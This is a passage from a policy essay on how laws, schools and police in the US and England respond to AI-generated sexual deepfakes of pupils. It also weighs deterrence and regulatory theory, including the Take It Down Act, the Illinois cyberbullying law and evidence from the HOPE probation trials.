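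On the other hand, Stanford HAI cites a survey in which a large majority of under-18s recognised that making deepfake nudes of other children is illegal. If so, most pupils do not need a new statute to learn this, although they may have learned it from publicity about new statutes. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, says people who use apps to make such images deserve to be shunned, but doubts that a badly drafted ban helps that norm form.

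### Devices, warrants and strangers

Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that without access to an offender's devices or browsing history, it is extremely hard to tell which service he used. No school or platform can demand either from a stranger. Schools and platforms also can't match a suspect's driver records to his profile picture on a pornographic site, as the FBI did in one case, according to Beck.

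The state can also act across borders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how, in June 2026, federal agents seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. Italian police had raised the alarm, and a federal judge issued the warrant. The Americans shared evidence under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, with French authorities, who then made an arrest in Nice. Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026) reports that the Manhattan district attorney carried out a similar operation in September against sites that carried images of 1,200 people.

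Still, some local institutions can search too. The US Supreme Court held in 1985 that staff at public schools need only reasonable grounds to search a pupil, whereas police generally need a warrant to go through a phone. But schools lack forensic skill and have no power over the company behind the app.

Schools and police both have little evidence once the messages have disappeared, as in Lafourche Parish. Copies may survive in screenshots or on the maker's phone, but police have to seize the phone before he wipes it. To get a warrant, they need grounds for suspicion, which usually come from pupils willing to talk to an adult at school. Closing websites has limits too. Koltai calls the trade "a bit of a hydra" because other services replace each one that shuts.

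### Victims who depend on their school

Stanford HAI found that schools sometimes fail to report incidents in time. Some staff did not know the law or found it ambiguous, and some interviewees suspected that schools wanted to keep incidents quiet. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who told NPR that he now has five or six such cases at any one time, thinks the decision to report should be simple. He says that no administrator who knew of child sexual abuse material would hesitate to call the police, and that a fake nude of a pupil is the same thing.

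However, criminal law also treats pupils unequally, because the outcome of a case that goes to the police depends on the state's statute and on how the local prosecutor uses it. And if schools hide cases to protect themselves, a legislature can penalise the schools without creating a new offence for pupils.

### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal part took effect immediately. A separate part requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counts seven offences, which cover both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for sexual deepfakes. A forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person who views it as a whole, so a crude collage does not qualify.

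Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the prosecution must prove that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish a forgery of an identifiable person. The Act treats forgeries of adults and minors separately.

| | Forgery of an adult | Forgery of someone under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Further elements | She did not consent to publication; she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting; it is not a matter of public concern; the publisher intended harm or caused it | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
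| Maximum for publishing | 2 years in prison | 3 years in prison |
| Maximum for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

Courts can also impose fines, and must order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of the equipment used. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors do not have to prove lack of consent, because a child's agreement makes no difference, but they do have to prove the defendant's purpose. A pupil who says he was only joking may still have meant to humiliate the victim, but prosecutors must prove that he did. When the victim is an adult, proof of harm is enough.

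The offence has two gaps that matter in schools. First, it covers publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one. A boy who shows a fake to a friend on the bus, as one did in Lafourche Parish, has probably not published it online. Second, Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read it as disseminating to the public, which would exclude a message to one person. But one federal court, in a case about a different section of the same statute, treated Twitter direct messages as publishing. If the word is ambiguous, judges may have to choose the reading that favours the defendant.

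Franks's organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, also fears that an abuser who appears in an intimate image beside his victim could rely on the Act's exemption for people who publish such images of themselves.

### Altered images of children, and the states

The Take It Down offence does not cover publication that already counts as child pornography under federal law, which carries a much harsher penalty of five to twenty years in prison for distribution. Federal child pornography law has long covered "morphed" images, in which someone alters a picture of a real child so that the child appears to be engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Sexually explicit conduct includes a lascivious display of the genitals but not every nude, so some fakes of classmates may not count as child pornography, and the Take It Down offence can apply to those.

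State law had more gaps, and some states had never covered morphed images. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) reports that a man's AI-manipulated pictures exposed such a loophole in Maine in the summer of 2025. Legislatures have since moved quickly. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by 9 January 2026, but only 18 had legislated on both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults.

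### Offences in England and Wales

English law covers making sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to share, without consent, an intimate image that shows or appears to show another person, with up to two years in prison if the aim was to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such a fake of an adult, even if the maker never shows it to anybody, and of asking somebody else to create one. Both came into force in February 2026. Magistrates try these two offences and can imprison offenders. Fakes of children fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which Parliament extended to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. South Korean law is broader, and since 2024 has punished people for possessing or watching a sexual deepfake.

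### Free speech

Supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real intimate pictures without consent, largely because those laws protect privacy. That reasoning is harder to apply to a deepfake, which does not reveal the victim's actual body. The US Supreme Court also held in 2012 that speech does not lose its constitutional protection merely because it is false. Senator Cory Booker briefly delayed the Take It Down Act over vague wording and potentially overbroad penalties. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bond, 2025), a memorandum to House members by a former Justice Department official, defended the law as constitutional and targeted. The elements in the table help that defence, since they exclude matters of public concern and require harm or a harmful purpose.

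Laws against the tools are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that bans nudification technology. Masnick, who has no sympathy for the company, thinks the law is plainly unconstitutional because it covers far too much.

### The first prosecutions

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* lists at least six adult victims, as well as boys from his community whose faces he used. He posted more than 700 images, and his phone held 2,400 more suspect images and videos. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He later received a 15-year sentence, according to 404 Media's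 *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

Most of that 15-year sentence must come from the older offences. The new offence carries at most two years for a forgery of an adult, and it cannot apply to anything he published before 19 May 2025, five months into his campaign.

Two other defendants show more clearly what the Act adds. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a 51-year-old from New Jersey over about 360 albums of sexual deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and a 20-year-old from Texas over about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* states that each faces up to two years in prison if convicted. Neither complaint alleges stalking, so without the Act prosecutors might have had no federal charge to bring.

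In July 2026, Beck knew of only these three defendants and concluded that the Act was useful against the most prolific offenders but unproven against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images. Prosecutors still use older laws for many AI cases. The U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) that a Utah man received five years in September for possessing digitally altered images of children. On 4 December, Thrasher (2026) reported in *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI* the guilty plea of a 67-year-old who had put the faces of four real children into abuse images.

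NBC News found only 36 state and federal cases in three years that involved or mentioned AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The national reporting centre flagged roughly 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 alone, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026). These figures suggest that an offender's chance of facing a court is low, but they do not give a prosecution rate, because one offender can generate many reports and many suspects live abroad.

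### Offenders under 18

The adults in these cases are the people legislators had in mind. Some sponsors of state bills admitted to Stanford HAI that they had not really considered child offenders when drafting the bills and were unsure what should happen to those children. Yet in most of the cases Faranda-Diedrich has worked on, both the victims and the makers were 14 to 16.

Charges against minors appear to be rare in the United States. Supporters of criminal law can blame schools that keep cases quiet and the fact that Congress and the states passed the statutes only recently. Some interviewees for Stanford HAI's brief rejected the idea that the minors were merely children making bad decisions, and one legislative interviewee favoured criminal punishment because they considered the act itself adult in nature. Others doubted that a 14-year-old understands the harm well enough to justify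 a charge, and the brief agrees with them.

An offence need not lead to prison, though. The two 14-year-olds in Pennsylvania got probation, and a few states now require counselling or an educational programme for young or first-time offenders. Faranda-Diedrich wants schools to call the police sooner, but he also wants pupils taught about the harm so that they do not offend in the first place.

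## The case for laws that oblige institutions to act

Faranda-Diedrich's main complaint is about schools that keep cases to themselves, and a criminal statute aimed at pupils does little about that. In the usual version of this position, the statute instead requires the school to act, the school deals with its own pupil, and the police come in only above some threshold of seriousness. Teachers keep the cases they are best placed to handle, but they can no longer choose to do nothing. The Take It Down Act's removal rule similarly requires platforms to act.

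The three designs below differ in who decides where the threshold lies. A legal duty could also weaken the informal norms that schools rely on heavily.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, supplied much of the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how government agencies should police businesses. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If the firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. The regulator moves back down once the firm cooperates.

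Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion because it is cheap, which leaves money for the worst offenders, and because a regulator who treats a well-meaning firm as a crook loses its goodwill. But persuasion works on a reluctant firm only if the firm knows that the regulator can escalate. They therefore expected agencies with severe powers in reserve to use them least.

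A duty to act creates two enforcement pyramids. The school's pyramid for pupils runs from a conversation with parents through suspension to expulsion and referral to the police. The state's pyramid for schools might run from advice through public criticism to lost funding or a lawsuit. A school that never uses its own pyramid risks the state's sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them becomes punishable. School anti-bullying laws come close to this.

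The pyramid fits some AI misuse badly because it assumes that the regulator will meet the offender again and has time to escalate step by step. A pupil's first offence may be very serious, as it was for the two Pennsylvania boys who made about 350 images. A fake nude can also spread through a school before anyone has tried the second step. Supporters of a duty to act therefore need a rule that sends some cases straight to the top of the pyramid.

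### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, uses divorce to explain how a law can shape disputes that never reach a court. Most separating couples settle money and custody between themselves, but each side knows roughly what a judge would order if the talks failed. A parent whom the court would favour can hold out for more, so legal rules give each side what Mnookin and Kornhauser called a bargaining endowment. Uncertainty about the court's decision also weakens whichever parent is more afraid of losing.

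The parents of a girl shown in a fake image are in a similar position when they bargain with her school. If the school has no legal duty to act, they can appeal to the head teacher's conscience, threaten publicity or hire a lawyer. The threat of publicity is weak because their daughter may badly want to avoid it. If a statute gives the school ten days to investigate, they can point to the deadline.

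The law affects private bargaining only when people know about it. Ellickson's ranchers mostly misunderstood trespass law and settled their disputes without reference to it. Likewise, parents and pupils could not use a legal duty in bargaining if they had never heard of it.

### Illinois: deepfakes as cyberbullying

Illinois added deepfakes to an anti-bullying law that its schools already had to follow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0338*, in force since 1 July 2026, defines cyberbullying to include posting or distributing a digital replica of somebody without their consent. The conduct must also cause a pupil reasonable fear of harm to their person or property, substantially affect their health, or substantially interfere with their academic performance or participation in school life. The bill passed both chambers unanimously, according to WAND TV (2025), and the civil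 liberties group ACLU of Illinois supported it.

When a pupil reports a deepfake, the school's policy has to provide for the following steps:

1. A named member of staff receives the report. Pupils can report anonymously, but the school cannot impose formal discipline on the strength of an anonymous report alone.
2. The school tells the parents of every pupil involved, including the accused, within 24 hours of learning of that pupil's involvement.
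3. It checks that the incident falls within its jurisdiction, and makes all reasonable efforts to finish investigating within 10 school days.
4. It offers the victim information about counselling and other support, and meets parents who want to discuss the findings.
5. It chooses a response, which may include counselling or restorative measures (structured ways of repairing harm that keep the offender in school). The Act sets no fixed penalty.
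6. Once a year, it sends the state anonymised data on each verified allegation and the action it took.

Schools must publish the policy online and distribute it to parents, pupils and staff every year, which should help bring it into the bargaining that Mnookin and Kornhauser described.

The new clause has gaps. It covers posting and distributing a fake but not making one, so it doesn't cover a pupil who keeps a fake on his own phone. It may not cover a boy who passes his phone around on the bus either, although the Act's general definition of bullying includes sexual harassment and could cover him. The Act applies to images sent from a private device away from school only if they substantially disrupt the school's work. It also sets no threshold for calling the police. Victims keep their civil and criminal remedies. Taxay (2026), in *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes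 as new law takes effect*, reports that the state's criminal statutes are unchanged, so a pupil could still face a felony charge.

The state's own pyramid includes only mild sanctions. If a school does not file its policy and ignores a written request for 14 days, the state board publishes a notice of non-compliance on its website. A school that fails to send in its data cannot get an anti-bullying grant. Both sanctions are for missing documents, and the Act has none for a school that files everything but mishandles a case. A victim at such a school would have to rely on other law, such as Title IX, the federal ban on sex discrimination in education.

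### What Illinois schools did

The three principals interviewed in *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026) reacted in different ways. Daniel Krause of Willowbrook High School had started adding terms such as "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy before the law passed. Arwen Lyp of Downers Grove South changed nothing, because she thought the word "cyberbullying" already covered the new offence. Jeff Wardle of Buffalo Grove planned training for all pupils and asked his school's police officer to talk to them about deepfakes.

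Wardle also runs "reentry meetings", where a suspended pupil and those he hurt talk before they share a classroom again (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). He wants pupils themselves to object to deepfakes by saying, "Hey, we don't do that here." He and Krause would both call the police if they thought a case warranted an investigation. Lake Zurich High School had a case earlier in 2026, before the law took effect, and according to Taxay it reported the matter to the police and then ran online safety sessions for pupils and families.

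These accounts come from a few willing principals and describe plans more than results. They do show that the law left each school to decide when to involve the police. The state education board told Taxay that responses to specific incidents remained a local decision. The board published its 409-page guidance on AI in schools on 9 July, eight days after the new definition took effect. Hancock (2026), in *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance*, found no rules or mandates in it. Illinois Lawyer Now's *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance* (2026) adds that it contains templates but no single model policy that a district could adopt unchanged.

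Naming deepfakes in the statute may still have been worthwhile. In a 2024 survey that Taxay cites, more than 60% of teachers said their schools had not shared any policy on AI-generated sexual images. A principal who had never considered the issue now has a deadline for doing so, and an accused pupil's parents can no longer argue that the bullying policy doesn't cover fakes.

### Pfefferkorn's proposals

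Riana Pfefferkorn, who wrote the Stanford HAI brief, recommends three changes to state law. The first is to state explicitly whether schools must report fake nudes and real nudes that someone shares without consent. Most American states require school staff to report suspected child sexual abuse to the police or child welfare services. The legal definition of abuse includes using a child to produce sexual images, but a nudify app needs only a photograph, and the child takes no part. Teachers therefore cannot tell whether the duty applies, and schools that guessed wrong have faced police inquiries and lawsuits.

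Her second recommendation resembles the Illinois law. Defining deepfake nudes as bullying would bring them under the bullying policies that schools must already have, and so oblige schools to prepare for them. She cites a proposed Texas bill that would also have let schools discipline pupils for threatening to release such images. She argues that states should go beyond definitions and encourage detailed response plans and funding to carry them out.

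The third is that children should not face the same consequences as adults. Pfefferkorn wants legislators to consult teachers, child psychologists, and advocates for victims and for young offenders before choosing penalties, and she prefers behavioural help, such as counselling, to punishment.

The first and third recommendations can conflict. If a state decides that every deepfake nude is reportable abuse, schools must send every case to an outside agency and can no longer choose a graduated response. Reporting to child welfare services would reduce the problem, since they can arrange help without criminal charges, but many laws let staff report to either them or the police. Pfefferkorn asks states to clarify the duty but doesn't say how far it should extend, so the severity of the conflict depends largely on how each legislature writes the law.

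### England: a written threshold

England has done more to define the threshold. The UK Council for Internet Safety's *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes* (2024) is non-statutory advice for schools, written with the police, and it covers images that pupils make with AI. A teacher who learns of an image passes the case to the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, who holds a review meeting. The school should refer the case to the police or social services immediately if any of these applies:

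- an adult is involved;
- someone has coerced, blackmailed or groomed a child, or there is doubt about a child's capacity to consent;
- the image appears to show sexual acts that are violent or unusual for the child's stage of development;
- the image shows sexual acts and a child in it is under 13;
- a child is at immediate risk of harm, for example because she is suicidal.

If none applies, the school may handle the case alone, provided the safeguarding lead has enough information to judge the risks and the school can manage them through its own support and discipline. Staff record the decision and keep it under review.

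A typical fake nude of a 14-year-old classmate may meet none of these five conditions. But the same guidance also requires schools to refer every "aggravated" case to the police, a category that includes any image taken or sent without the pictured child's willing participation. A sexual deepfake lacks consent by definition, so on the most natural reading English schools should always refer one. A safeguarding lead who worked only from the list of five could still reasonably decide to handle it within the school. The September 2026 rule that schools must treat such images as a safeguarding incident obliges them to act but does not resolve the inconsistency about police referral.

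### Recording a crime without punishing it

Referral to the police in England seldom leads to court. Police must record every report of a child sharing a nude image as a crime, under the College of Policing's *Responding to the taking or sharing of nude and semi-nude images* (2016). They can then close the case with "outcome 21", which the Home Office introduced in January 2016. It means that police have identified a suspect and might be able to prove the offence, but further action would not be in the public interest. Police may use it only if the incident was not abusive and they find no exploitation, grooming, profit motive, malicious intent or persistent behaviour.

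In 2016/17, the code's first full year, police forces in England and Wales recorded more than 6,200 offences of under-18s sharing or possessing sexual images (National Police Chiefs' Council, 2017). They closed 2,079 of these, about a third, with outcome 21, and charged 63 children, down from 150 two years before. Offences had risen by 131% over those two years, so the share that led to a charge fell from roughly 5.6% to 1%. Some cases were still open when the council published, so both the 2,079 and the 63 may have risen later. The fall can't be attributed to the code alone, since police dropped other cases because the evidence was weak or the victim did not want a prosecution.

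An outcome 21 record can still affect a child in adulthood, though this is uncommon. It is not a conviction, but a chief officer may disclose it on the most detailed kind of background check if it seems relevant to the job. The College of Policing's template letter tells families that disclosure is unlikely unless a pattern of similar behaviour emerges.

The code was designed for teenagers who willingly send pictures to each other. Outcome 21 requires non-abusive conduct, so it will often be unavailable when a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and passes it round. Even so, the schools' guidance expects formal sanctions against a child only in exceptional circumstances. England has in effect separated the decision to involve the police from the decision to prosecute. An American teacher working under an unclear reporting law cannot count on that separation.

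### Whether law displaces norms

This position depends on the law supporting local norms. If a legal duty to act displaces those norms instead, it could leave pupils less protected than before.

The best-known evidence of displacement is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents did not collect their children by 4 p.m. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, and then six of the centres began charging a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose for two or three weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed high after the centres abolished the fine at the start of week 17. Lateness hardly changed at the four centres that had no fine.

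Gneezy and Rustichini gave two possible explanations. Parents may have feared some unknown consequence, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small bill. Or they may have regarded the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. If the second explanation is right, the centres lost a norm that they could not restore by withdrawing the fine.

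The risk for schools comes from fixed penalties. If pupils learn that the punishment for a fake nude is three days' suspension, some may decide the fun is worth it, and a school district might treat a modest fine for late reporting the same way. The Illinois law mostly avoids this problem because it sets no penalty for pupils, and a district cannot pay to remove a public notice of non-compliance. The experiment was also small and confined to one city. Its fine was less than the cost of an hour's babysitting, so its results have little bearing on severe penalties.

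*More Order with Less Law* (2001), a laboratory study by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck, suggests that people are less likely to honour contracts when the chance of enforcement is moderate than when it is low or high. Participants decided whether to enter contracts that the other side might break. When enforcement was weak, they had to choose partners they could trust, so honesty was rewarded. Strong enforcement made cheating unprofitable. Moderate enforcement gave participants enough confidence to stop being careful but didn't deter cheats. A legal duty that everybody knows about and nobody enforces might likewise make parents and pupils less careful without deterring misuse, if they assume that the authorities are dealing with the problem.

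*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), by Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, models what happens when a law is much stricter than people's existing behaviour. In the model, people are paired with partners, and each prefers to act much as others do. A law sets a limit on behaviour, and the authorities catch some offenders themselves but also depend on reports from partners. People who obey the law gain from reporting an offender, because this forces him to behave more like them. People who break it stay silent, since a report would expose them as well. If the limit is far stricter than the prevailing norm, many people break it, so few can safely report and enforcement weakens further. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that such laws can backfire, and that tightening the limit in stages may work better because norms have time to follow.

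The effect could be strong in a school. Suppose a fake image reaches a group chat of 30 pupils, and each pupil who hasn't forwarded it has a 10% chance of telling a teacher. If 3 have forwarded it, 27 can report it safely, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94%. If 27 have forwarded it, only 3 can report it safely, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

A statute that makes an offender of everyone who received or forwarded the image can silence the pupils the school most needs to hear from. English law runs this risk because possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime. The guidance for schools tries to offset it by having staff reassure pupils who were sent an image that they were right to speak out. In Illinois, a principal can respond with just a conversation when someone admits to forwarding the image, as long as no prosecutor pursues the case.

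### What anti-bullying laws achieved

State anti-bullying laws come closest to a real test of this approach, because they impose duties on schools and leave punishing pupils to the schools. Georgia passed the first in 1999 and Montana the last in 2015, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

*Associations Between Antibullying Policies and Bullying in 25 States* (Hatzenbuehler et al., 2015) matched the survey answers of 63,635 high school pupils to the contents of their states' laws. In states whose laws contained at least one component recommended by the US Department of Education, pupils had 24% lower odds of reporting being bullied and 20% lower odds of reporting being cyberbullied. Three components were consistently linked to less bullying of both kinds: a statement of the law's scope, a description of the prohibited behaviour, and a requirement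 that districts write and implement their own policies. This supports the Illinois approach of naming the conduct and leaving the rest to districts. But the study compared states in a single survey year, and states with better laws may have had safer schools for other reasons.

Studies that follow states over time deal with part of that problem. In *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Work?* (2017), Joseph Sabia and Brittany Bass found that the average law had little effect, but where states required strong, comprehensive district policies, bullying fell by 8 to 12% and school violence by 7 to 13%. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers* (2022), by Daniel Rees, Sabia and Gokhan Kumpas, covers the period from 1993. They found that the laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal behaviour, most of all among girls and among gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers, and estimated that the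 suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13 to 16%.

The estimate for suicide carries particular weight because a new law may change what pupils call bullying, and that change alone would not affect the number of deaths. Marizen Ramirez and colleagues (2016) found signs of such a reporting effect in Iowa, where more pupils said they were bullied just after the state's law took effect. The figure later fell, but not below its earlier level. But suicide among teenage girls is rare and has many causes, so the estimate is sensitive to other changes in the same states.

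Together, the studies are evidence against the fear that a legal duty on schools displaces the norms against bullying, at least when the duty is detailed. If displacement were the main effect, bullying should have risen where the laws were most demanding. The studies provide little evidence on how the laws worked, whether by improving supervision or by changing attitudes. None of them measured sexual deepfakes, and pupils may respond differently to an offence that one boy can commit alone at home in minutes.

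### Paperwork and over-reporting

Critics of a duty to act object that staff will spend their time on paperwork to protect the school and will refer trivial cases upwards to be safe. The Illinois timetable shows how much work a duty can involve. If a school there had a case like the Pennsylvania one, and all 59 girls were its pupils, staff would have to make diligent efforts to reach the families of 61 children within a day while also trying to find out who had the images.

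American data support the first half of the objection more than the second. New Jersey requires school staff to log incidents and superintendents to certify the totals. In 2024–25, 29 districts reported zero incidents to the New Jersey Department of Education, up from 19 a year earlier. On Long Island, verified cases of bullying, harassment and discrimination under New York's law fell from 2,587 to 1,906 in the same year, according to Newsday. The drop might be due to safer schools or to less verification. DeWitt (2024), in *New Hampshire bullying incidents have stayed mostly steady*, reported that New Hampshire's state board chairman also doubted that his state's figures gave a full picture.

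Illinois asks for data only on verified allegations, so a school that verifies fewer of them looks safer. The data rule can therefore reward the inaction that the duty to act is supposed to end.

Over-reporting is the more serious worry in England, where a report automatically becomes a recorded crime. Police attributed 16,330 offences involving indecent images of children to suspects aged 10 to 17 in 2024, according to the *National Analysis of Police Recorded Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation* by VKPP, a police research programme. VKPP thinks many of these offences involve pictures that children took of themselves. Police have tried to limit the damage by listing children in the milder of these cases as "involved" instead of as suspects. VKPP also warns that a statutory duty to report child sexual abuse, which the government put before Parliament in 2025, could change the number of offences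 reported to police.

Anonymous surveys of pupils would help with both problems, because a school cannot improve its results by failing to verify complaints, and no child gets a police record by answering. The Illinois Act already requires each school to assess its bullying policy against factors such as how often pupils are victimised, and to publish the findings, but it lets each school choose its method.

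## Whether likely local punishment deters more than rare prosecution

A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate risks punishment from his school and from a court. The school can act quickly, but its penalties are fairly mild. A court can punish him much more severely, but few cases reach one, and those that do may take months. Supporters of local control expect the likelier, quicker penalty to deter him, while supporters of criminal law expect more from the harsher one. The studies of anti-bullying laws cannot settle this, because they show little about how the laws worked.

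### A simple model of expected punishment

Criminologists call the likelihood of a punishment its certainty and its harshness its severity. The simplest model of deterrence multiplies the two and reduces the result for delay:

expected punishment = p × S × dᵗ

Here p is the probability of punishment, S is its severity, and t is the number of months before it arrives. The term d discounts the punishment for each month of delay, as δ does in the repeated-game condition for norms.

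Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit of severity is one day's suspension and d is 0.9. The school has a 30% chance of catching the boy and would suspend him for five days, a month after the offence, so his expected punishment is 0.30 × 5 × 0.9 = 1.35. He also has a 2% chance of a conviction, which would come after a year. For the court to be as strong a threat as the school, 0.02 × S × 0.9¹² must equal 1.35, so S must be about 240. He would have to dread the court's sentence as much as 240 days' suspension, which is longer than a school year and about 48 times the school's penalty. The lower probability accounts for a factor of 15, and the longer delay for about 3.2.

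The result depends heavily on the school's chance of catching him. If it is only 5%, as it might be where staff doubt that the images exist, the court's sentence need only seem as bad to him as a 40-day suspension to deter him equally. Many boys would think a criminal record worse than that, so the court would deter them more.

The two threats can also add up, since a school may suspend a boy whom police later charge. A sentence as bad as 100 days' suspension would add 0.56 to the school's 1.35. But if fear of the police kept enough witnesses quiet to halve the school's chance of catching him, the total would drop to 1.24, less than the school's threat alone.

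### Certainty against severity

The model gives probability and severity equal weight, but real offenders do not. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, and again in *Deterrence* (2017), that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes the 2013 review for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment.

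Two of the studies that Nagin relies on examine what happens when young people pass from juvenile to adult courts, where penalties are much heavier. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 in individual crime histories from Florida and found a very small one that was nowhere near statistically significant. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans. When young men reached the age at which their state tried them as adults, their own estimate of the risk of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in the offending they reported. If the move to adult penalties has so little effect, adding a year or two to the maximum sentence for a sexual deepfake is unlikely to change pupils' behaviour much.

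Severity matters up to a point. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of a short jail stay made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction were arrested about 20% less often than comparable people who did not. Nagin concludes that severity has diminishing returns. A few days' detention may deter people whom nothing deterred before, while extra years on a long sentence add little deterrence. A school that catches every offender but only talks to them may therefore deter fewer pupils than one would expect from its catch rate.

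Nagin's explanation for why the certainty of punishment deters so strongly supports both sides. Much of the harm from an arrest is informal, such as the disapproval of family and friends or the loss of a job, and it happens whatever the court later decides. A suspension also brings in the parents and becomes known around the school. But an arrest probably carries more shame, so calling the police could deter pupils even where prosecutors seldom bring charges.

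His evidence on policing is harder to apply to AI misuse. Police seem to prevent crime mainly by being visible where it happens. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Making a fake image at home is more like fraud, since no patrol could see it. In a school, the closest equivalent to a patrol is the friend who sees the picture, and the boy's risk depends on whether that friend will tell an adult.

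Nagin also questions the delay term. People prefer to pay a fine later, but they may want to get other punishments over with, so a long wait could make those punishments worse. If delay makes no difference in the worked example, the court's sentence has to match 75 days' suspension instead of 240. That is still 15 times the school's penalty.

### Swift and certain punishment in Hawaii and elsewhere

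In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, began punishing probation violations mildly but reliably. His programme, HOPE, dealt with probationers who used drugs, about two-thirds of them methamphetamine users. Each began with a formal warning in open court. They then took random drug tests, about six a month at first, while people on ordinary probation took one a month, on a scheduled date. Every detected violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few days in jail.

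In *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) reported that positive drug tests fell by more than 80% in three months in the HOPE pilot, and that participants were arrested less than half as often as similar people on ordinary probation. A randomised trial with several judges produced comparable results. According to the National Institute of Justice, HOPE participants were sentenced to an average of 138 days of incarceration in the year, against 267 for those on ordinary probation. Judges who imposed longer jail terms for a first violation got no better compliance.

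Hawken and Kleiman warned that a less skilful version of HOPE might not do as well, and a larger trial supported their caution. The trial randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives the main outcomes.

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
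|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 40% | 44% |
| Convicted again | 28% | 26% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| At least one recorded violation | 89% | 82% |
| Missed an appointment with a probation officer | 30% | 44% |

The researchers found no real difference in arrests, convictions or revocations, but HOPE participants attended more appointments and were less likely to test positive for drugs a year later. They also had more recorded violations, though this may only be because closer monitoring caught more violations.

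Poor execution does not easily explain the disappointing result. According to CrimeSolutions, the US justice department's database of programme evaluations, every site met a basic standard on at least 9 of the model's 11 elements, although some were slow to hold hearings. CrimeSolutions rates the programme ineffective. Keith Humphreys and Beau Kilmer objected in a 2020 article to calling the replication a failure, and the trial's researchers said that results depend on what ordinary probation is like locally. Ordinary probation in Hawaii had been lax, with few tests and even fewer sanctions, so HOPE had a lot of room to improve on it.

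For schools, the Hawaiian results suggest that a short suspension may work as well as a long one if it reliably follows the offence. The later trial suggests that swift, consistent punishment adds little where supervision is already adequate. If so, a school that ignores fake images would gain much more from a firm procedure than one that already investigates them.

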